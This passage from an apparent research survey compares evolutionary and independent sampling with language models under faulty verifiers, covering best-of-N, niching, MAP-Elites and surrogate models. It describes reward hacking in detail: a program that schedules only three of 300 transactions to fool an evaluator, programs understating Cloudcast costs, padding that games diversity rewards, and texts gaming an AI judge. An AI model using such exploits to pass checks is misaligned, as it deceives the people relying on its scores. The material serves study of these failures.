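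This can happen even if the filter and the reward model are very accurate on average. If a share ε of answers has this fault, a sample of a few times 1/ε answers will almost always contain one, however small ε is. For large N, the outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe answers have more of the highest reward scores among those that pass the filter. In the experiments with language models, the chance that an unsafe answer outranked every safe one rose with N, and this caused most of the increase in unsafe results.

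Wachi and colleagues also tested a version of pessimism that selects among the answers that pass the filter. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass, and let C be the coverage of the selection method relative to them. The probability of returning an unsafe answer is then at most

κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

If κ is 1% and C is 2, the limit is about 11% for any N. At C = 1 the method ignores the reward score and still returns an unsafe answer 1% of the time, so gentler selection can't remove the unsafe answers that the filter misses. It can even be less safe than best-of-N when the reward model reliably scores unsafe answers low, because it still returns some answers that strong selection would remove.

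### Selection pressure over many generations

Boltzmann selection and other forms of weak parent selection in evolutionary algorithms resemble these remedies, but they usually serve to preserve variety and so help the search reach a higher score. The search normally still returns the highest-scoring candidate it has found, a final step equivalent to best-of-N over everything it has generated. If the score is wrong, this step can undo the benefit of the earlier weak selection.

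Weak selection also adds up over generations. If each generation selects parents with chances proportional to e^(λ × score), then t generations of selection alone multiply a candidate's relative frequency in a large population by a factor proportional to e^(tλ × score). Five generations at λ = 2 are equivalent to one at λ = 10, and 25 are equivalent to one at λ = 50, where a third of the results in the earlier table were exploits. Any limit on selection pressure would have to apply to the whole search.

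The formula for divergence doesn't apply to evolved candidates, because the model generates them with their parents in the prompt. In the earlier example, an exploit needs two changes, each with a chance of 1 in 100. A sample of 200 independent answers contains the exploit 2% of the time, while an evolutionary search finds it within 200 candidates about 60% of the time. If the search returns the exploit whenever it finds it, the divergence of its output from the base model is at least 4.8, while the formula gives at most 4.3 for 200 independent samples.

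The closest measurements come from reinforcement learning, where each training step also builds on the one before. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, much faster than the logarithmic growth under best-of-N. But reinforcement learning also needed more divergence before the gold score declined, and it reached a higher peak for the same proxy score. Divergence therefore does not directly measure damage, and evolved answers will not necessarily decline sooner.

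None of these studies tested its remedy on evolved answers. HedgeTune could compare proxy and true scores for evolved answers, but a setting calibrated on independent answers might be wrong for evolved ones. Pessimism's guarantee depends on the reward model's error on the base model's answers, and that error may be much larger on answers that have gone through many rounds of selection. Wachi and colleagues exclude beam search and other step-by-step methods from their results.

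Caution is harder to apply because both ways of training the predictor have drawbacks. A predictor trained only on first drafts may penalize evolved answers because they have improved. Retraining it on each new generation would avoid this, but once an exploit had spread through the population, the predictor would learn to treat it as familiar.

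## Evolution compared with independent sampling at equal cost

Evolution is more exposed to exploits than independent sampling, so it is worth using only if it finds clearly better answers. Mind Evolution's large lead over best-of-N suggests that it can, but Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates, and a revised candidate usually takes more compute than a fresh one because its prompt includes earlier candidates.

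### Seeds and iterations

Researchers call one independent run of a search a *seed*. A budget of 8,000 programs allows 40 seeds of 200 iterations each, or fewer, longer ones. Most papers rank methods using results from one to three seeds. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether such rankings hold under other budgets.

The experiments compared three program-evolving systems on five tasks, running each system on each task with 40 seeds of 200 iterations and GPT-5 mini as the model. OpenEvolve keeps an archive of programs divided into islands, EvoX also evolves its own rule for selecting parents, and AdaEvolve adjusts its search according to recent progress. Three tasks came from the computer-systems problems introduced in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025). PRISM assigns language models to processors, Cloudcast plans data transfers between cloud regions,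 and transaction scheduling orders database transactions so that they finish sooner. The fourth task was to pack circles into a square. The fifth, the Heilbronn triangle problem, is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

The table shows the expected best score from one seed and from 40. Higher is better, and the Cloudcast and Heilbronn scores are in thousandths and hundredths:

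| Task | Seeds | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Cloudcast | 40 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn | 1 | 2.96 | 2.93 | 3.04 |
| Heilbronn | 40 | 3.52 | 3.39 | 3.50 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1 | 4,255 | 4,229 | 4,766 |
| Transaction scheduling | 40 | 4,386 | 4,973 | 21,277 |

EvoX ranked last on Cloudcast with one seed but first with 40. The one-seed result is an average, while the 40-seed result depends on the best runs, so extra seeds help a system whose results vary widely more than a consistent one.

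The best way to divide the budget between seeds and iterations also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each. This difference is less meaningful than it looks, because running 40 full-length seeds instead of one raised either system's PRISM score by less than 0.1%.

### The transaction-scheduling exploit

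AdaEvolve's score of 21,277 came from an exploit. The score on this task is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time needed to complete three workloads of 100 transactions each. The program that scored 21,277 had a makespan of 46, while EvoX's best program had a makespan of 227. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports an improvement in score from 4,329 to 4,348 with GPT-5, which corresponds to a reduction in makespan from 230 to 229.

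It did this by scheduling one transaction from each workload and leaving out the other 297. The evaluator checked that a schedule listed no transaction twice, but not that it listed them all. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds found this exploit. OpenEvolve's best program used a milder version of it, leaving out about 45 transactions.

A smaller study would probably have missed the fault. Three seeds drawn at random from AdaEvolve's 40 have a 15% chance of including at least one of the two exploits, and ten seeds have a 44% chance. The exploits also distorted the ranking for a single seed. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 seeds averaged about 3,900, and that average would put AdaEvolve last instead of first.

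Oved and colleagues described the exploit but kept its score in their tables so the results would be comparable with earlier work. In October, Oved, Pony and colleagues audited the programs for *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026). They went through each seed's programs in order and kept track of the best one that scheduled all 300 transactions. They re-ran a new candidate only if its score would beat that program's, which took about six runs per seed instead of 200. They applied the same check to 8,000 programs that the model had written independently.

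The ratio of AdaEvolve's best score to the best score from independent sampling was 5.06 before the audit and 1.02 after it. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04.

In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. The researchers dropped three seeds in which exploits had filled the top of the archive. Dropping them makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show what those seeds would have found if the evaluator had been correct from the start.

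Cloudcast had a fault that was harder to detect. Its simulator calculated a plan's cost from network data that the program returned, so a program could deliver everything and still understate the cost. Rerunning the program gave the same false cost. The researchers caught these programs only by comparing the returned network with the original. EvoX's best program was one of them, and removing it lowered EvoX's ratio from 1.08 to 1.05. The two studies appear to share the same runs, so this exploit may also have helped EvoX reach first place on Cloudcast in September.

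In 22 of 120 seeds on PRISM, the best program failed a check on the logged share of requests served. The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem validate the output themselves, and the audit found no exploits on those two problems.

Anyone comparing two search methods should therefore first audit the best programs from both under the same rule. Checking only the surprising winner is unfair, because a large independent sample can contain exploits too. The audit may also need to cover more than the task's basic rules. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for valid inputs on which 30 evolved programs did worse than the human-written originals. They found 49 weaknesses, and in about half of them the evolved program ran much more slowly. They didn't test independently sampled programs, so their results can't show whether evolution makes such weaknesses more common.

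### Counting tokens

Oved and colleagues ran the October study mainly to measure how many tokens each program took, counting every model call, including retries. An evolved program took an average of 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. An independent program took between 4,100 and 6,000, or about a sixth as many. A budget of 30 million tokens is enough for about 1,100 evolved programs at 27,000 tokens each, or 6,000 independent ones at 5,000 each.

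The next table shows evolution's best score divided by that of independent sampling, after the audit. Each range covers the three systems:

| Task | Cost of an evolved program, in independent samples | Ratio at equal numbers of programs | Ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
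| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Using the same number of tokens, evolution outperformed independent sampling by 23% to 28% in the three Heilbronn comparisons. It was ahead by 5% or less in 11 of the other 12 comparisons and slightly behind in one.

Switching to tokens is fairer, but it changed the results less than the paper's title suggests, and far less than the audit did. Evolution's average lead fell only from 9% to 7%, because independent sampling had almost stopped improving. On every task except Cloudcast, the last doubling of the sample raised independent sampling's best score by less than 1.4%.

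A lead of a few percent can also matter a great deal. In circle packing, the best results have radii that sum to about 2.636, and a result 4% lower would be about 2.53. Researchers compete over differences of about 0.0001.

The comparison also ended while evolution's scores were still rising, because the pool of independent programs ran out. The 8,000 independent programs used 28 to 48 million tokens, depending on the task, while 40 full evolutionary runs used 194 million on average. Oved and colleagues therefore regard evolution's measured leads as lower bounds. This is reasonable for tasks where independent sampling had levelled off, but less convincing for Cloudcast, where the last doubling of the sample still improved the score by 3.6%, about as much as evolution's whole lead.

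The results also depend on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern on the two mathematical tasks, with leads of 17% to 26% on Heilbronn and 1% to 7% on circle packing. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, evolution's average lead was 30% when both methods used the same number of tokens, and on Cloudcast it was 53% to 59%.

### Simple baselines and hill sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system with an archive and many settings, with two simple baselines on nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. One baseline drew independent programs. The other wrote programs in groups of 20 and showed the model three programs chosen at random from those in the previous group that had run successfully. Both baselines used scores only to pick the final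 answer, not to choose what the model saw.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second baseline did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain. One likely reason the baselines did well is that each program could run for five minutes and do its own numerical optimization, so the model needed to write a good optimizer only once.

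Changing the problem's formulation helped more than changing the search. On one problem, where lower values are better, all the methods reached 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues let the programs adjust more coefficients and rescaled the formula, all the methods reached 0.3482. Prompts also mattered, as ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with expert hints but in only one of three without them.

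Hill sampling, which edits only the best program so far, falls between independent sampling and a full evolutionary system. Beck and colleagues used it to find a circle packing of 2.63598 in 14 rounds of 512 edits, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. It clearly beat repeated edits of the original program on that task, but not on a problem about sets of integers. On a third problem, adding archives, sub-populations and several ways of increasing variety did not significantly improve the results. Beck and colleagues matched the methods by number of model outputs, not tokens. This probably matters less here than in the comparisons by Oved and colleagues, because each prompt contained one program in both methods.

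A much larger study, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), supports the case against complicated systems. Its baseline was essentially the same method as hill sampling. The study compared 30 search set-ups on 12 combinations of model and problem, using 3.1 million model outputs. After correction for multiple comparisons, none was significantly better overall than the baseline, and the full OpenEvolve versions ranked lowest. Some additions helped on particular problems. For example, occasionally returning to a random earlier program improved the results of two models on the Heilbronn problem.

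### When revision is worth the cost

Although a revised program costs as much as six fresh ones, evolution can be cheaper than independent sampling when a good program needs several separate improvements. Suppose each improvement appears in one attempt in ten and raises the score by itself. If the program needs two, independent sampling takes about 100 attempts on average, while evolution takes about 20, which cost as much as 120 fresh programs. If it needs three, independent sampling takes about 1,000 attempts, while evolution takes about 30, which cost as much as 180 fresh programs. Oved and colleagues similarly attribute evolution's success on Heilbronn to a long series of possible improvements.

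Evolution loses its advantage over independent sampling if the first improvements don't raise the score, as with GenProg's tests. Noisy scores can also reduce the advantage, as in Li's simulations.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, provide the clearest evidence that revision itself can be worthwhile. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 600,000 tokens for each of 40 programming-contest problems. The methods could see results on a few public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score:

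| Method | Programs tested per problem | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted by the researchers | 27 | 1,402 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |

Independent refinement writes a program, revises it up to five times using the test results, and then starts again from scratch. FlashEvolve, the researchers' own method, usually starts later attempts from the best program so far. Both significantly beat the other two methods, but neither was clearly better than the other. The benefit therefore came from revising programs in response to test results, with no clear added benefit from starting new attempts from the best program so far.

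ShinkaEvolve's archive took up almost half of each prompt, which left fewer tokens for new programs. That wasn't its only problem, because with twice the tokens it tested more programs than FlashEvolve and still scored lower.

Starting from the current winner is also risky. On one problem, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs because all its later attempts started from a program that passed no public tests. Independent refinement is less prone to this failure because it regularly starts over.

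FlashEvolve's leads over best-of-N on two further benchmarks weren't statistically significant. On one of them, a set of ten newer contests, independent refinement scored slightly below best-of-N.

Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, suggest why the answer varies between problems. They divided a fixed number of model calls between T rounds of N edits to the best program, so that T = 1 is best-of-N. With 128 calls and an 8-billion-parameter model, the best division beat best-of-N by 0.12 on circle packing, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. The researchers chose the best division after seeing the results, which slightly favours revision. On a problem about spacing points evenly, the lead was 0.10 with 128 calls but 0.02 with 512, when scores were close to the maximum.

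They also ran searches that made one edit at a time, and some got stuck at low scores. Based on case studies, they propose that each task has one good type of algorithm, and that the model writes it more readily for some tasks than for others. If the model rarely writes it, a search needs many fresh attempts to find it, and revision helps only after that.

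## Niching, islands, novelty search and quality diversity

A search needs both new attempts and revision of earlier ones, and nobody can know the right balance in advance. Several methods in evolutionary computation keep refining the best candidates while protecting others long enough to improve. Researchers developed them to counter deception and premature convergence, problems in which the score itself is correct. If the verifier is faulty, the methods' value depends largely on whether an exploit works in only one kind of candidate or in all of them.

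### Competition between similar candidates

*Niching* methods make candidates compete mainly with others like themselves. In *fitness sharing*, candidates that are close together have to split their score. The search measures the distance d between every two candidates and calculates how much they share:

s(d) = 1 − d/δ if d is less than δ, and 0 otherwise

Here δ is the sharing radius. Selection then uses

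effective fitness of x = f(x) / (sum of s(d) over the whole population, including x itself)

An isolated candidate shares its score with no others and keeps all of it, while ten copies of a candidate that scores 90 get 9 each. Under proportional selection, the population settles where all effective scores are equal. If two distant peaks have heights of 90 and 30, a population of 40 ends up with 30 candidates on the higher peak and 10 on the lower one, each with an effective score of 3.

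*Crowding* works at the replacement step instead. A child competes only with the existing candidate most similar to it, often one of its parents, and replaces that candidate if the child scores higher. A strong candidate in one region therefore doesn't push out weaker ones elsewhere.

Both methods need a meaningful measure of distance between solutions. For bit strings, the number of differing bits is a natural choice. Distance is much harder to define for text, because two answers can make the same argument with almost no words in common, or differ by one word that reverses the conclusion. A distance based on wording would protect paraphrases as if they were separate ideas.

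### Islands, restarts and age layers

An *island model* divides the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. The islands are independent runs if they never exchange candidates, and they behave like one large population if they exchange them constantly. Mind Evolution is closer to the second case. Its islands exchange plans after every generation, so a dominant design can reach all four within three generations. In *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), programs migrate only occasionally and an island's best program never leaves.

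A *restart* replaces the population when progress stops, usually after saving the best candidate. If one run in five reaches the region of the best solution, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten runs will reach it. The independent refinement that did well on programming contests is also a restart method.

Adding a few new candidates to an old population achieves much less, because they immediately lose to candidates refined over many generations. *Age layers* prevent this by letting candidates compete only within their own layer. Each layer has an age limit, say 10, 20 or 40 generations, and a candidate's age counts from the generation in which its oldest ancestor entered the search. A candidate that exceeds its layer's limit moves up if it outscores a candidate in the next layer, and is discarded otherwise. The search regularly refills the bottom layer with new candidates, so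 a new design has ten generations to improve before it competes with older ones.

### A comparison on evolved prompts

Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, tested several of these remedies on one problem. Their system starts with a prompt that contains worked examples, and each mutation deletes one to four tokens. The final prompt often looks like gibberish but improves the model's accuracy. For the comparison, GPT-2 sorted Yelp reviews into five ratings, and each search tried up to 10,000 prompts. The results are averages over three starting prompts.

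In the basic algorithm, children competed with their parents for places, and the population converged prematurely. The researchers then tried these changes:

- choosing parents at random, to reduce selection pressure
- temporarily enlarging the population when progress stopped, which let weaker candidates reproduce (they call this an immigrant-like strategy)
- a partial restart after five generations without progress, which replaced everyone with random mutants of the current population, whatever their scores
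- fitness sharing with a radius of two tokens.

The partial restart worked best of these, and it was the only one that kept making clear progress after about 4,000 prompts. Fitness sharing was slow. Most of the variants ended with worse results than the researchers' own design, which discards the parents and selects the next population from their children. One version keeps the best 30 of 50 children.

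This is a form of comma selection, which Dang and colleagues proved can take exponential time on some deceptive landscapes. It may have done well here because mutation could only delete tokens. Every child is shorter than its parent, so discarding the parents forces the population to keep moving to shorter sequences. A language model that rewrites programs can return to an earlier design even when parents are discarded.

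Fitness sharing didn't get a very fair test. With a radius of two, a child shares nothing with its parent unless the mutation deleted only one token, which happens a quarter of the time. The scores were also a problem because they were negative for questions where GPT-2 preferred a wrong answer. Dividing a negative score by a larger number raises it, so if a prompt's average was negative, sharing would have rewarded crowding. Negative averages are plausible for a model that got only 31% of the reviews right before any pruning, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the scale of their scores was to blame.

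The comparison covers one task and one small, old model. Its mutations were random deletions, so it is not evidence about language models as mutation operators.

### Novelty search

*Novelty search* removes the score from parent selection altogether. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced the method. It records what each candidate does, its *behaviour*, and rewards it for being far from the behaviours already seen:

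novelty of x = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

where d₁ to d_k are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours in behaviour space. The neighbours come from the current population and usually also from an archive of earlier candidates. The most novel candidates become parents, and the search stops when one of them happens to meet the goal.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that an objective can itself mislead a search, and its maze experiment is the standard demonstration. Each candidate is a neural network that steers a simulated robot. An ordinary search rewards robots that finish close to the goal. In the hard maze, a dead end lies just short of the goal, and the route to the goal first leads away from it, so the ordinary search usually gets stuck in the dead end. Novelty search rewards robots for finishing where earlier ones haven't. Once a few robots have reached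 the dead end, finishing there again brings no reward, and the search spreads to the rest of the maze. Novelty search solved the hard maze significantly more often than the ordinary search did.

This works because many different networks produce the same behaviour, so the search only has to try enough networks to cover the maze. If the maze has 100 squares and the behaviour is the robot's final square, there are only 100 behaviours to find. Recording the robot's position at five moments instead allows up to 10 billion behaviours, and a search could keep finding new routes without ever reaching the goal. The same could happen if the maze had no outer walls, because a robot could remain novel forever by driving further away.

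Language model outputs have a behaviour space more like the open field than the maze. *Evolve to Inspire* (Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues, 2025) used novelty search to get varied pictures from an image generator, with GPT-4o-mini rewriting the prompts. It measured the distance between images' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their content. By one measure, a pool of images contained the equivalent of 3.6 distinct ones, twice as many as with an adapted quality-diversity method. In about one run in five, though, an image drifted away from the original subject. That is tolerable for someone looking for ideas, but a search for a mathematical proof that rewarded only novelty would mostly find new incorrect proofs.

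Novelty search ignores the score when it chooses parents, so an exploit gets no extra offspring for scoring well. But the search still needs a rule for when to stop and which candidate to return. If that rule uses the faulty verifier, the search ends at the first exploit the verifier accepts.

### MAP-Elites

*Quality diversity* brings the score back, but only for comparisons within a niche. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the behaviour space into cells and works as follows:

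1. Pick a random candidate from the archive.
2. Mutate it.
3. Measure the child's score and its behaviour, which determines its cell.
4. Put the child in that cell if the cell is empty or the child scores higher than the candidate already there.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, write the goal as a sum over the s cells:

J* = max score in cell 1 + max score in cell 2 + … + max score in cell s

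A candidate that scores 40 in its own cell is as likely to become a parent as one that scores 100 in another. This protects low-scoring steps on the way to a better solution if their behaviour puts them in different cells. For example, on a trap function, an archive with one cell for each number of ones would keep the low-scoring strings between the false peak and the optimum.

The choice of cells therefore affects which candidates survive. An archive that sorts travel plans by length won't protect an unusual route if a better plan of the same length exists. Ding and colleagues learn the archive's dimensions from people, who look at three candidates and decide which of two is more like the third. A small model learns from these judgments to place similar candidates close together. They collect new judgments as the search improves, because the distinctions people draw among poor early candidates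 may not fit the better ones that come later.

### Near-duplicates and mixed models in program search

ShinkaEvolve combines its islands with a filter for near-duplicates. It computes an embedding of each new program and compares it with the embeddings of programs on the same island. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system discards the program if it isn't. In tests on circle packing, rejecting near-duplicates worked much better than accepting every program. The language model's judgment added little benefit beyond the similarity threshold.

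The filter saves evaluations but may reject useful refinements. Changing one constant in a long program can raise its score while leaving the similarity above 0.95. Zhang and colleagues found that the most successful models made frequent small improvements.

ShinkaEvolve can also choose parents using a weight that multiplies two factors, one that rises with the program's score and one equal to 1/(1 + number of children), so a program with nine children has a tenth of its original weight. On circle packing, this worked better than always editing the best program, which improved quickly and then levelled off. Hill sampling reached a similar packing by editing only the best program, but it generated 512 edits per round, whereas ShinkaEvolve used about 150 programs in total. With so many edits to choose from, a search may need less protection for weaker parents.

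These filters can't supply designs that the model never writes, but using several models might. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this in Core War, a game in which short programs try to crash each other in a simulated memory. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, each ran their own MAP-Elites search and sent their best program to the others after every round. The comparison allowed about 250 model calls per round in total, however many models took part.

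The four different models together filled 80.6% of the cells. A single search filled 63.0%, and four searches with the same model filled 59.0%, so splitting the work helped only when the models differed. Programs received from a different model were also more likely to land in an empty cell. Between 42% and 48% of them did, compared with 9% to 35% when all four searches used the same model.

The gain in playing strength was less clear. The best programs from mixed groups beat or drew with 70% to 85% of held-out human-written programs, compared with 54% to 83% for those from single-model groups, but there were few runs and the results varied widely. Donaghy and Rastogi also give contradictory accounts of which kind of group had the higher total score across cells, so the coverage figures are more reliable.

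Maheswaran and colleagues studied mixtures of models without an external verifier. The models repeatedly read groups of answers and combined each group into a new answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a single model's answers became more alike after the first few rounds, and fewer questions still had a correct answer in the population. With two models, the answers stayed more varied, and more questions kept at least one correct answer.

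Once the last correct answer is lost, combining the remaining answers rarely recovers one. On AIME 2025, the combined answer was never correct when all four answers in the group were wrong, and always correct when all four were correct. On another competition, it was correct 3% to 9% of the time when all four were wrong and 99% of the time when all four were correct.

Mixing models doesn't isolate the effect of variety, however, because the models also differ in strength. Maheswaran and colleagues have the stronger model write the first answers and handle the low-confidence groups. With two small Qwen models on AIME 2025, accuracy was 88% when the stronger model wrote the first answers and the weaker one combined them, but 65% with the roles reversed. Good starting answers could therefore explain part of the benefit of mixing.

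### Exploits in a diverse population

None of those experiments had a learned verifier. The circle-packing check and the Core War simulator compute their results directly, and Maheswaran and colleagues used the models' own confidence. We therefore have to infer the effects of a faulty verifier mostly from how each method works.

Diversity is useful because it slows an exploit's takeover. If four islands have no migration and each has a 30% chance of finding an exploit, there is a 76% chance that at least one finds it but only a 0.8% chance that all four do. Honest candidates therefore nearly always survive on at least one island, whereas in a single population one exploit could displace them all. Fitness sharing has a similar effect. If an exploit scores 100 and a distant honest solution scores 80, sharing leaves the honest solution with 44% of the population, whereas tournament selection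 would eliminate it. Sharing protects less if scores have no upper limit, since an exploit that scores 1,000 would take 93% of the population.

ShinkaEvolve limits how much a program's score can raise its parent weight. The score factor can't exceed 1 and is 0.5 for the median program, so an exploit gets at most twice the weight of a median program with the same number of children, however high it scores. The exploit can still spread in other ways, because its children start with full weight and the system also shows the model some of the top-scoring programs as inspiration.

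In the island example, legitimate candidates survive, but a search that returns the highest-scoring candidate still returns an exploit 76% of the time. The legitimate candidates are useful only if someone later checks the archive with a better verifier. The benefit can then be large, because the archive contains solutions that have kept improving rather than hundreds of variations on one exploit.

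Many exploits work in more than one kind of candidate, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. For example, a line of code that deletes the file of correct answers works in almost any program. Under crowding, a program without that line may be most similar to its own child with the line added, and the child replaces it. In MAP-Elites, programs with the exploit can take over every cell, since each cell keeps only its top scorer.

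An exploit can fill an archive quickly. Suppose an archive has 20 cells and an exploit occupies one of them. If half of its children keep the exploit, each child lands in a random cell, and the exploit always outscores honest candidates, the exploit fills the archive in about 280 iterations on average. The archive then looks diverse by the chosen measure but contains no honest candidates. The fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved with MAP-Elites came close to this.

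Mixing models can also make an exploit easier to find. If one model writes it once in 100 attempts and three others write it once in 10,000, then 800 attempts divided equally among the four have an 87% chance of producing it. If all 800 went to one of the other three models, the chance would be 8%. ShinkaEvolve's method for choosing among models could add to this problem. It favours models whose edits improve the score, with larger improvements weighted exponentially. If an exploit caused a sudden jump in the score, the model that produced it would receive more of the remaining calls.

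### Human ratings of an evolved archive

The most direct evidence comes from *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with language models as judges. It used MAP-Elites to evolve short texts, such as stories about a spy and a politician. One language model wrote new texts after reading earlier ones. Another judged whether each text was good and where it belonged on a scale of 20 cells, for example from romance to horror. Each run lasted 2,000 iterations.

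By the AI judge's scores, MAP-Elites clearly beat the alternatives, including simply sampling from a fixed prompt. People then rated some of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. The last column combines their quality ratings with the number of categories they recognised:

| Method | Human quality rating (1–5) | Human quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a fixed prompt | 4.13 | 0.767 |
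| Evolving for quality only | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| MAP-Elites, starting from hand-written examples | 3.90 | 0.772 |
| MAP-Elites, starting from the model's own texts | 2.23 | 0.383 |

MAP-Elites did better than evolution that selected only for quality, but its large lead over simple sampling disappeared. Each row covers only 15 texts, so small differences mean little.

The last row is the most worrying because the AI judge's scores showed no clear difference between the two starting points, while people rated the texts evolved without hand-written examples far lower. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which unusual texts evolved to score well with the judge and left poor writing across the cells. This outcome is very close to an archive with an exploit in every niche. The hand-written examples seem to have kept the search nearer to ordinary good writing, although they may also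 have helped by being better material to copy.

The AI scores and human ratings generally rose together, but they were not correlated among texts that the judge scored between 0.995 and 1. Exploits would produce this pattern, but so would several good texts scoring too close to the maximum for the judge to rank them. The low human ratings across whole archives are therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than the missing correlation among the top scores.

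The problem was easier to see when Bradley and colleagues used a cruder judge, which scored opinion pieces by how similar their embeddings were to the embedding of a short task description. The best-scoring texts came to resemble the description. In one matched comparison, people rated these texts 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for texts evolved under the language model judge. Each average covers only five texts, but the exploit is clear from reading them.

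### Gaming the measure of diversity

Diversity measures are also proxies, so rewarding them creates another target to exploit. The clearest example comes from training rather than search. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models to write groups of good answers that differed from one another, as measured by embeddings.

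When researchers trained the model on mathematics problems and rewarded only a correct final answer, it learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which made the embeddings more varied while leaving the answer correct. The researchers switched to a reward model that scores the whole response, so that padding could lower the quality score. The outcome therefore depends on how well the reward model detects padding.

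Results also depend on how diversity is measured. When Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a city to visit, a model trained to increase the average distance between its answers mostly recommended the same two cities. Average distance can reward this kind of repetition. If four answers form two pairs of duplicates with opposite embeddings, their average cosine distance is 1.33, while four answers whose embeddings are at right angles to one another average only 1.

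They prefer to measure variety with the *determinant* of the table of similarities between answers, which corresponds to the squared volume that the embeddings span. It is 0 for the two pairs of duplicates and 1 for the four answers at right angles. Training with a measure based on the determinant gave the widest range of cities. The determinant avoids the mistake of counting two clusters as great variety, but irrelevant text can still increase it.

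Training and search would produce padding in different ways. Training changes the model's weights, so the model can learn to repeat a rewarded trick on every question. In a search with fixed weights, the model has to pad its answer to the current question, and selection then has to keep that answer. An archive that assigns cells by embedding the full text would keep padded answers if each irrelevant ending put the same answer in a new cell. Later prompts would then show the model these padded answers as examples. Comparing only the final answers would prevent this on mathematics problems, but programs are harder to compare because unused code can make two copies of the same algorithm look different.

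## Checking the proxy score against true quality

Weak selection, a diverse archive or a penalty for unfamiliar answers can limit the damage from a wrong score, but detecting that the score is wrong requires a second, more trustworthy measurement of at least some candidates. Evolutionary computation has long used such measurements in *surrogate-assisted* search, which does most of its scoring with a surrogate, an approximate model that is quick to run, and the rest with the true fitness function, which takes more time or resources. Of the methods in evolutionary computation, this is the closest match to search against a reward model.

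### Surrogates and false optima

Engineers began using surrogate models because evaluating each design was slow. Jin (2005), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, gives the example of three-dimensional airflow simulations that take over ten hours per design. Researchers evolving art and music needed a person to judge every candidate, and that person soon got tired, so they trained a model on the person's opinions and used its scores instead. A reward model trained on human preferences likewise scores outputs so that a person doesn't have to judge each one.

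A surrogate can have a *false optimum*, a best point that is not an optimum of the true function. Suppose an engineer has measured a fan blade at angles of 1, 2 and 3 degrees, with scores of 50, 70 and 80. A parabola through these points peaks at 3.5 degrees with a predicted score of 81, so a search on the parabola ends there. If the airflow breaks down at that angle, the true score might be 40. When the engineer adds this measurement and fits a cubic curve through all four points, the peak moves back to about 2.7 degrees.

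Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002), in *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*, showed that false optima in a surrogate fitness function can make an evolutionary search converge to the wrong solution. Their remedy is *evolution control*, a set of rules for when the search must use the true function. Jin's survey lists three examples of searches that never used the true function, and in two of them the surrogate replaced a human judge.

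### Choosing what to check, and when

*Individual-based* control checks some candidates in every generation. *Generation-based* control runs the search on the surrogate for several generations, then checks a whole generation or only the best candidate. Both usually add the new measurements to the surrogate's training data. *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks* (Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, 2005) describes a version that retrains the surrogate on the checked offspring before it scores the others, so an error found by checking can affect selection in the same generation.

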